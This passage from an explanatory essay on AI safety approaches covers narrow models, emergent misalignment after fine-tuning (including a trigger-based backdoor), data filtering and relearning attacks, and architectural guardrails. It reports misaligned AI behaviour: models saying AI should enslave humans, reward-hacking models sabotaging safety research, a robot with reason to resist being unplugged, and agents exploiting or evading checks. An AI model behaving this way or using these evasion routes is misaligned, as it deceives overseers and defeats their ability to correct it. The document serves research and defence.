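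Human forecasters are the main protection. The National Hurricane Center combines several models, and its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions between updates. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) also reports his view that specialists matter more than ever, partly because they check live data from aircraft and satellites. But their job is becoming harder. The World Meteorological Organization's *Beyond the Cone* warns that a thousand scenarios contain more information about uncertainty than any forecaster can easily process. Researchers also do not fully understand why the model is so accurate.

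The model's success may weaken this protection too. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that the model has beaten the center's official predictions of storms' paths this season. Forecasters who overrule it will therefore often be wrong, and may stop overruling it even when it fails. This is the neglect of other safeguards that the National Research Council warned chemical companies about.

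### When the useful skill is the dangerous one

A narrow system can also be dangerous within its own field. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at a small American company that used AI to propose new medicines. Its software normally avoided molecules that seemed likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it listed about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules.

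Nobody made any of the molecules, and turning a predicted molecule into a weapon would take much more work. The experiment still shows a limit of the claim. The software could not have planned anything against the company, but it helped keep patients safe using knowledge that a poisoner would also want. Removing that knowledge would have removed the software's ability to protect patients.

Narrowness also removes a safeguard here. A general language model can read a request and may refuse it, but a chemistry model that receives only molecular structures cannot distinguish a drug researcher from a poisoner. Its developer has to protect against misuse in another way, such as screening users.

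Biological design models raise the same problem. They learn from large collections of proteins or genomes and generate new ones, much as a language model generates text. Scientists use them to look for medicines, vaccines and better enzymes. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that such models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses could be useful against drug-resistant infections, but the result also matters for safety because it showed that AI can design a whole working genome and not just single proteins.

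Safeguards have not kept pace with biological AI tools. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They placed 13 in the group of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open for anyone to download. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* states that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

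Some developers leave dangerous viruses out of the training data. Others restrict access, which gives up some of the benefits of open science. There is also a barrier outside the model. A design is harmless until somebody makes it, and many companies that manufacture DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In a study led by Microsoft researchers and published in *Science*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the checking software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and they limited access to the sensitive details. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

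That is a large improvement, but order checking is an active safeguard that must keep up with each new generation of design models. It also protects only against people who order from a company that checks. The design models remain as capable of harm as before, so limiting a model to biology does not prevent this hazard.

### Systems built narrow and systems made narrow

Many products described as narrow are general language models with further training for one job. A company might fine-tune a model on legal contracts and sell it as a contract assistant. Its purpose is narrow, but unlike a weather model, it has already learned about people, computers and much else. Fine-tuning changes how the model is likely to behave but seldom removes its underlying abilities. An inspector can often check for these abilities in a minute by asking the contract assistant to write a computer program.

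Fine-tuning for a narrow job can also change how a model behaves in other fields. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without disclosing them. None of the examples was about ethics, power or people.

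The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what someone who felt bored might try. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

Several comparisons help to locate the cause:

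| Model | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | None |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | None |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | Almost none |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code given without warning | About 20% |

The third row is the most informative. The code had the same flaws, but the user had asked for them, so the assistant was not deceiving anybody. Emergent misalignment therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code. Betley and colleagues also compared the model with one fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. That model was far more willing to help with them but gave fewer misaligned answers to the open questions, so emergent misalignment is not simply the loss of a tendency to refuse.

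The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team had selected. On a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, showed a weaker effect. The models also gave these answers in conversation, and saying that AI should rule is much easier than carrying out a plan to make it happen.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. About half of the model's answers were misaligned when the marker was present, but almost none were when it was absent. A tester who did not know about the marker would probably have approved the model.

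A later OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), offers a fairly convincing explanation. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that changed during this kind of fine-tuning, and found one that was most active on text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model can already imitate many kinds of character, and training on deceptive code makes it act more like the kind who would write such code. Further training on just a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

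Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why the model does not learn only the narrow lesson. They produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, then tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well. Ordinary fine-tuning did not achieve this, and they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. The broad change fitted the training examples more efficiently, so training favoured it.

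Drexler expected strong optimisation to make systems narrower, and here it made them broader. However, his argument required training to penalise effects outside the task, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. When the researchers added such a penalty, training produced the narrow result he expected. His reasoning still holds, but a developer cannot assume that a product meets the conditions it requires just because the training data cover only one subject.

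The effect also occurs without deliberately bad data. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning became more likely to deceive and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this increase, although the model still cheated. This resembles the security class result in the table because in both cases the same act had different effects depending on what it implied about the model's character.

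A fine-tuned contract assistant therefore has neither of the weather model's protections. It keeps its general abilities, and its narrow training might change how it behaves on other subjects. Its developer should test it on subjects far from contracts, though a team that thinks of the product as narrow would see little reason to.

### Putting narrow systems together

Even systems that really are narrow can together form a broad one. Drexler's proposal, comprehensive AI services, is built on this idea. It describes a growing collection of systems that each perform a task, including the task of developing new services. Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a surface and each service as a tile covering part of it. A coordinator sends each task to the nearest tile. If a task falls in a gap, a service that builds services makes a new tile.

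One way to do this is to describe tasks and services as lists of numbers and measure how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (*t* · *s*) ÷ (|*t*| × |*s*|)

Here *t* is the task, *s* is a service, *t* · *s* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |*t*| and |*s*| are their lengths. Suppose the first number stands for language and the second for weather. A request to explain a storm forecast might be (1, 3), a translation service (3, 0) and a weather service (0, 2). The similarity is about 0.32 for translation and 0.95 for weather, so the coordinator chooses the weather service. Real systems would use hundreds of numbers. Shopping sites already match customers to products this way.

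Drexler wrote that an extensible collection of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) also wrote that "Automated service development is general intelligence". But he denied that a collection of services must behave like a single agent with one goal.

A general language model can now provide the same breadth more directly by acting as the coordinator. Suppose a trading company gives an agent access to the hurricane model, a route planner and a purchasing system, and tells it to maximise profit. The agent learns where a storm will strike, buys every generator in the region before the public warning, and sells them at ten times the price. It devised this plan and used the three services to carry it out. Each service did its job correctly, and none could have devised the plan on its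 own.

A general agent can also make some narrow systems easier to misuse. Specialist software is often hard to use without training. If an agent can translate an ordinary request into the input the software needs, more people can use it, including people who want to do harm. Assessors of a biological design model should therefore check which agents can call it, as well as what it can do alone.

In reply to the problem of combination, Drexler argued that a group of services need not share a goal, and that some can compete with or criticise others. He argued that secret cooperation would be fragile if there were many services, they differed in training and information, they kept no memory between tasks, and a single honest critic could expose the rest. He also expected developers to meet harmful interactions early and on a small scale, and to learn which arrangements to avoid.

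These design rules are sensible, but real systems can easily depart from them. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents cooperated. They had similar training, and those that objected did not stop the others, so two of Drexler's conditions were missing. The incident does not refute his argument, which was about question-answering systems that developers deliberately keep apart. But it suggests that having many services offers little protection when they all run on similar models.

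Drexler conceded that linked services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and called for more study of how to avoid it. He thought it would be particularly difficult to deal with people who deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. He hoped there would be little demand for general agents, because services could supply nearly everything they offer. But a person who wants a profit without supervising the work would value such an agent highly, and can now assemble one from a language model and a few connections. The hurricane model would still be unable to plan anything, even if a dangerous agent called it.

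## Models trained without dangerous knowledge

A weather model cannot explain how to make a poison, because nobody trained it on text. Some developers try to give a general language model a similar gap in one dangerous subject by removing documents about it before training. This is the closest AI counterpart to keeping less cyclohexane on site, and Kletz's slogan fits it well, since a model cannot leak a method it does not have.

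The claim is also unusually easy to test. Researchers can train two models of the same design, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and compare how much knowledge each contains that would help a person cause mass harm.

### How filtering works

1. The developer chooses a subject and collects examples of documents about it, along with harmless documents on neighbouring subjects.
2. Engineers use these examples to build a classifier, a program that scores how likely a document is to be about the subject. It may be a list of words or a small language model.
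3. The classifier scores the training documents. Software removes those above a chosen threshold and often adds others, so that the total amount of text stays the same.
4. The developer trains a model from the start on the remaining text.
5. Testers compare it with an unfiltered model on the dangerous subject, on related subjects and on general ability.

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that mistakes are expensive because they may not become apparent until the end of a long training run.

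### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They wanted to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. To avoid handling the most dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a public test of related but fairly harmless knowledge.

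A language model extracted a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject. The simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A more selective version passed those documents to a second classifier, which put many of them back. Even when the team used both stages throughout, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

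The word list was deliberately broad. In one check, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were actual targets. If the same rates held for a collection with 10,000 dangerous documents, filtering would leave 200 of them in the training data and remove about 12,500 harmless documents.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Model filtered with the word list |
|---|---|---|
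| Target biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Target biology, without seeing the choices | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the first three tests. Filtering removed all measurable knowledge on the second test, but only about 42% of the model's advantage over guessing on the first. The second test is probably the better measure, because multiple-choice questions contain hints to the answer. Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but some hints may remain.

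General ability hardly changed, and some filtered versions scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model. The team also tried adding documents of false biology, hoping to make the lack of knowledge last longer. This did not clearly help, and it often raised scores on the target biology, perhaps because the model learned more of the subject's vocabulary.

### Other filtering experiments

Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to identify text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their chosen filter cut a model's score on a test of such knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general ability. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above that. The unfiltered model had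 little of this knowledge, so the experiment does not show how well the filter would work on a model with much more of it.

The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on all the training data. When Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on documents that a classifier needing less compute had flagged, the model's score on the weapons test rose slightly. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer may therefore have to train a model to find out whether a filter works.

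OpenAI saw no clear benefit from limiting the biology data used to train its open model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered out hazardous biosecurity text and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Most facts appear in many documents, so this result is weaker evidence about removing a subject's data entirely than about reducing it.

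Filtering by document is crude because an article about greenhouse farming may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and the filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained on word-filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse in biology, but its scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

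Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better on whole fields of science or engineering than on niche topics. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often do not publish how much data they removed.

### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Most developers deal with dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, by training the model to refuse or by running classifiers that block risky questions and answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months in conversations with contractors. A lapse like this exposes much less if the model never learned the material.

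Unlearning is a more ambitious approach, in which developers alter a finished model until it does badly on a chosen subject, but the knowledge may still be in the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the subject comes up. They then fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the target biology did not change. General articles could hardly have taught that biology, so the model with circuit breaking must have kept it.

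Researchers can also measure the difference by fine-tuning a model on the missing subject and counting how much text it needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used this test on a small model trained on Wikipedia, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used it on models with up to about a billion parameters. Rathi and Radford reported how the methods compared.

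| Experiment | After unlearning | After filtering documents | After filtering words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 13 million tokens | 85 to 92 million tokens | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | Baseline | 1.5 times the baseline | 13 times the baseline |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 150,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 230,000 tokens |

The first two experiments favour filtering, although removing whole documents gave only a small advantage in the second. The third does not compare the methods directly, because Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model they had already filtered. The amounts also differ by a factor of hundreds between experiments, so none of them is a general measure of how long filtering lasts. Some of the fastest recovery may come from learning style, because a model that has learned how medical papers are written can predict them better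 even if it has learned little medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method filters the data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. That is still only 0.01% as much text as it was trained on.

Shilov and colleagues instead reserve part of the network for the dangerous subject. Documents the classifier has identified can change only that part, which the developer deletes after training. Documents the classifier missed also tend to change mainly the reserved part, so the method handles mislabelled data better than filtering. Relearning the subject took 92 million tokens, the same as after their stricter filter, but the method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

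### How the knowledge can return

Anyone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and their filtered models resisted substantially, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards. They acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms, and that an attacker who could do 100 steps could probably do thousands. Good data may be harder to get. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, which might stop a lone amateur but probably not a government.

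The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. Filtering alone is a weak justification. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) spent about $80 on computing to restore the performance that protein models had lost through filtering. Filtering is more permanent when the model stays on the developer's servers and customers cannot fine-tune it.

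A user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt, without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking prevented this. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the summary, all of the defences failed.

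After a model is released, a customer could add a search tool that finds such documents automatically. The experiment supplied the right passage, so it did not measure how well a filtered model would search for one. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could read the documents directly, so the model would add little. This argument is more convincing for a single clear document than for scattered technical papers that a novice could not understand without help.

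According to Rathi and Radford, one advantage of leaving dangerous knowledge out of training is that a model should write more reasoning when it has to work through an unfamiliar subject, which gives a monitor more evidence. But this depends on the model writing its reasoning down, which GPT-6 Astra often does not do.

**Reasoning from related science.** Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a model can reconstruct a dangerous method from harmless material. *Deep Ignorance* could not settle it, because even the unfiltered model scored only 45% on general knowledge. Drexler's point about information suggests a limit, since reasoning cannot supply facts that come only from experiments. However, a more capable model may need fewer clues. Rathi and Radford warn that it might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. They recall that GPT-2, an early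 OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short phrases quoted in those documents.

The developer could also add the missing material later at a reasonable cost, since Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. They suggest releasing the filtered model to the public and offering a complete one to trusted users. The complete model would be useful for medical research, but it would carry part of the hazard, so the developer would have to protect it from theft and misuse.

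### What filtering leaves in and takes out

Filtering a subject out of the training data does not remove tendencies such as deceiving users or pursuing high scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, but needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers, even after safety training.

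Chen and colleagues propose filtering out research that describes how AI systems could deceive people or cheat in training. This might make such behaviour less likely, but they have not tested it. Filtering also could not remove the incentive to cheat that reinforcement learning creates. The agent that flipped over the red Lego brick learned to cheat from its reward, without having read about cheating.

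Filtering also removes harmless knowledge, a loss that is easy to overlook. O'Brien and colleagues reported no overall loss of unrelated abilities, but their test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the dangerous knowledge they targeted. A vaccine researcher might find the filtered model much less useful than its general scores suggest. Filtering out computer security would likewise make a model less useful to defenders.

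Developers can loosen a block more easily than they can restore knowledge filtered out of a model's training data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping legitimate work, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. A developer that had filtered out too much biology would have to train the model further, which gives developers a reason to filter cautiously. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and unnecessary personal data from a new model's training text, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

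The method also works on subjects that are not dangerous. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a government or company could use the same filters to remove a historical event or a political viewpoint. If the filtered dataset were public, other developers might train on it without knowing that anything was missing. Users would struggle to notice the gap, since a model that never learned about an event would not reveal the omission by refusing to discuss it. Developers who filter for safety could make abuse easier to detect by publishing which subjects they remove and how much text they discard.

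## Safety rules built into the architecture

A model that never learned virology can still delete a company's files. Some researchers therefore want to prevent harmful actions regardless of what a system knows, by building a safety rule into the part of the system that chooses or carries out each action. The rule is meant to stop a capable system from doing something its operators would forbid. A fair test would compare it with an equally capable system whose developers have only trained it to avoid such actions.

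Three proposals build safety rules into an AI system in different ways. Objective-driven AI puts the rules in the goal that the system plans towards. Guaranteed Safe AI requires a mathematical proof that the system will follow the rules. ARYA uses a separate program that must approve each action.

### Objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed objective-driven AI in a 2022 position paper. He was then at Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing such systems. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" rather than through fine-tuning, the method used for language models.

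The system chooses what to do in four steps:

1. A perception module turns sensor data into a summary of the present state of the world.
2. A planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model, which has learned how the world responds to actions, predicts the resulting state.
4. A cost module scores that prediction. The task cost measures how far it is from the goal, and the guardrail cost penalises danger. The planner keeps searching for the sequence with the lowest total.

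In slides from a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) describes the guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". Let *s* be the present state, *a* a sequence of actions and *M* the world model, so that *M*(*s*, *a*) is the predicted result. If *T* is the task cost and *G* the guardrail cost, the planner looks for the *a* that minimises

*T*(*M*(*s*, *a*)) + *λ* × *G*(*M*(*s*, *a*)),

where *λ* sets how heavily the guardrail counts. In this version the guardrail is only a price. If breaking the rule saves 50 points on the task and costs 40 in penalties, the planner will break it. AMI Labs writes of planning a task "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a stricter version:

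minimise *T*(*M*(*s*, *a*)), subject to *G*(*M*(*s*, *a*)) ≤ 0.

Here the planner must reject any plan with a positive guardrail cost, however well it does the task.

Either version has an advantage over training a model to refuse. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that fine-tuning covers common questions but leaves many rarer ones on which a language model can fail. A guardrail applies to every plan, however the user words the request. But it scores the predicted state, so it protects people only if the prediction is right about what the rule covers.

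### A rule that holds only in the model

AMI Labs lists industrial process control among its intended uses. Suppose a planner controls how fast a chemical flows into a cooled tank. A faster flow makes more product and more heat, and the tank must not exceed 80°C. From past data, the world model has learned that

temperature = 20 + 6 × flow,

with the flow in litres per minute. The planner chooses a flow of 10, which gives a predicted temperature of exactly 80°C and satisfies the rule.

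The 20 in the formula is the temperature of the cooling water. The model has no variable for it because it never varied while the company was collecting the data. On a hot day the water arrives at 28°C and the tank reaches 88°C, but the planner still calculates a guardrail cost of zero. A thermometer in the tank would let the planner correct the flow, but only after the tank had exceeded the limit.

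Optimisation makes the error more dangerous. Because production rises with the flow, the best permitted plan is always at the limit, where any error in the unsafe direction breaks the rule. LeCun also told Manyika that his world models should discard details they cannot predict, and that the levels that predict furthest ahead should discard the most. Some simplification is unavoidable, but a detail that is hard to predict can still matter for safety.

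An engineer who knows that the water temperature varies can require the rule to hold at any water temperature up to 30°C. The flow must then stay below about 8.3 litres per minute, which reduces production by 17% and keeps the tank at 78°C on the hot day. But if scale builds up inside the cooling pipes, so that each litre per minute adds 7.5 degrees instead of 6, the tank will reach 82.5°C even with water at 20°C, because the safety margin allowed only for warm water.

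LeCun also wants future systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are, so that a planner could avoid plans with uncertain results. That would help with unfamiliar situations the system can perceive. But this model receives no information about the water or the pipes, so it can't distinguish the hot day from any other.

### What the guardrail should measure

In the 2022 design, a hard-wired module called the intrinsic cost contains the permanent rules. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it covers damage to the agent and violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints". A separate module, the critic, learns to predict future costs.

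Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company and in other people's joy. A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Byrnes writes that deleting that drive would not be enough, because almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell, is easier to achieve if the robot stays switched on.

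Drives such as kindness are hard to specify. Byrnes imagines a developer who has people rate video frames for signs of joy, pain and praise, trains a network on the ratings, and then freezes it inside the cost module. An AI might score very well by keeping people drugged and grateful. The planner searches for whatever scores well, so it might also find strange images that fool the network. If the module were immutable, nobody could correct these flaws.

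One reply is that a vision paper can leave details for later, and that people cooperate despite having selfish drives. Byrnes answers that people also have innate drives towards kindness, which nobody yet knows how to program, and that this detail is too important to postpone. The criticism is strong for a general-purpose agent, but it matters much less for a factory robot that must stay out of a marked area, because a sensor can measure the robot's position.

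The guardrail may also be less permanent than "immutable" suggests. In the passages Byrnes quotes, another module, the configurator, can adjust the intrinsic cost for different situations. The cost module also depends on the perception module and the world model to describe the world. If further training changes how they represent a nearby person, the same frozen code could start to measure something else. AMI Labs says it aims to build controllable systems but reports no test of a guardrail.

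### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call for stronger evidence than a low score from a planner. They define a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification in the world model, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it will not. Operators use only the AIs or outputs that pass this check.

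Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The researchers compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

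The AI can remain a black box, because the proof concerns what it does, not how it works. But the proof is only as good as the other two components. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5. An uninterpretable simulator learned from data is at level 1, and one that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Standardised tests are at level 2, and automated attacks on the system are at levels 4 and 5.

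They also give a simple formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a plan proven safe for *n* steps will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

With an error rate of one in 1,000, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps. These are minimum figures, since many errors would do no harm. To guarantee 99.9% over 1,000 steps, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. That rate needs evidence, which for a learned model would probably come largely from tests, the method the proof was supposed to improve on.

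Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

- **Uncertainty can be part of the model.** A world model need not predict exactly what a person will do. It can list a range of possible behaviour, and the verifier can require the rule to hold for all of it, as the engineer did with the cooling water.
- **Dangerous AI would need accurate models too.** An AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against people would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
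- **Every safety method makes assumptions.** This one writes them down.

The last reply is the most persuasive, because an inspector who reads "the cooling water is at 20°C" in a list of assumptions can ask what happens when the water is warmer. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker. A plan needs accurate predictions only about the things it depends on, while a guarantee needs them about everything the plan might damage. Even if an AI has an accurate model, people might not be able to read it.

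Writing the specification is a separate difficulty, because it can miss what people want, just as the reward for the red Lego brick did. Examples from Dalrymple and colleagues show how much the difficulty varies. For an AI that translates a program into another programming language, the specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. For a household robot, it includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which a verifier cannot use until somebody defines harm. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the difference between what people intend and what they specify a "semantic gap". This gap tends to grow when a machine takes over decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement.

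### Where proof is practical

Engineers can already prove useful properties of systems that are narrower than a general agent that browses the web and runs commands. Dalrymple and colleagues cite probabilistic guarantees that robots will avoid collisions, proofs that a controller will keep a drone or other machine within a safe region, and verified security properties of medical device software. Researchers have also translated some simple kinds of program and proved that the translation preserves the program's meaning.

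Other uses seem feasible because their specifications are short. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof for a synthesiser would cover only what its specification describes. If the specification were a list of known sequences, the proof would not cover redesigned proteins like those that the order-checking software failed to detect in the Microsoft study.

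Even a correct proof covers only what its model includes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so Dalrymple and colleagues would extend the proofs to the chips and sensors.

Another obstacle has been that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised work. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of this work. Users would not have to trust the AI, because a program of a few hundred lines, written by people, can check a finished proof. AI systems have since become much better at formal proof, so the proposal's verifier is now more practical. Easier proofs help most with tasks like program translation, where people can already state what they want. They do not help people notice that the model is missing something, such as the temperature of the cooling water.

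### ARYA's safety kernel

ARYA is a commercial system made of many small models, each covering one piece of a problem, such as how a beam bends. It can also modify its own code. The paper *ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026), written by the developer's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes an "Unfireable Safety Kernel" that no component can turn off or bypass, not even the one that rewrites the system.

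The kernel runs as a separate service with its own cryptographic identity. A component that wants to change anything must send the kernel a request, and the change goes ahead only if the kernel returns a signed token. Proposed changes to ARYA's own code must pass five stages:

1. A program inspects the new code and rejects changes to protected modules.
2. Z3, software that checks logical statements, tests whether the change preserves the stated safety properties.
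3. The kernel approves or refuses the change.
4. The new code runs in isolation.
5. The system repeats its full set of tests.

The Z3 check took a median of about 2 milliseconds, far below the design target of 100 to 500 milliseconds, so formal checks can be fast when the rules are explicit. In the drug-manufacturing version, the kernel enforces 14 physical constraints and blocks settings that would exceed thermal safety limits.

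Separating the kernel from the rest is good engineering, because a faulty component cannot sign its own request. The guarantee still requires that no change can bypass the kernel, that the signing key stays secret, that the rules identify the dangerous actions, and that the people who run the servers leave the kernel in place. "Unfireable" means that ARYA's components cannot remove the kernel, but an engineer with control of the servers could presumably replace it.

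ARYA's own rules can also change. The version for military guidance requires a person to approve actions, but the end user can adjust that setting. The system can improve its own safety validation, but only if there is a proof that the change preserves the stated properties. The limits on self-modification loosen as ARYA builds a good record, although a good record alone is not enough to pass the sanity test.

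Dobrin and Chmiel report that the kernel blocked all 40 attempts to bypass it, but they do not describe the attempts. Even if these were a random sample of realistic attacks, blocking all 40 would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 7% of such attacks succeed. A determined attacker can make more than 40 attempts and needs only one to succeed.

The kernel could also create a hazard. If every change needs a token, a kernel that crashes or wrongly refuses a request could block a helpful action, such as opening a cooling valve, so a plant would need another way to open the valve. ARYA is also not an alternative to a general coding agent, since it solved none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software.

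### Classes of protection

All three proposals present safety as part of the architecture, but most of their protection is active:

| Part | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail cost in a planner | Active | It must recognise danger in a predicted state |
| Verifier that checks each action | Active | It must run, and reject the bad ones |
| Proof that a fixed program cannot do something | Inherent, for that behaviour only | The program lacks the behaviour even if nobody is checking |
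| ARYA's approval of requests | Active | The kernel must identify a dangerous request |
| Separation between ARYA's kernel and other components | Passive | It keeps them apart without judging what they do |
| Choosing the rules and keeping the checker in place | Procedural | People must do it |

Calling the active parts inherently safer because they are built in would apply the term too broadly, much as New Jersey's guidance does. If the checker fails, the AI can do as much damage as one with the same abilities and connections that never had a checker. A program proven in advance is different, but the proof must cover the version in use, so a software update can end the protection.

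### Trusted backup controllers

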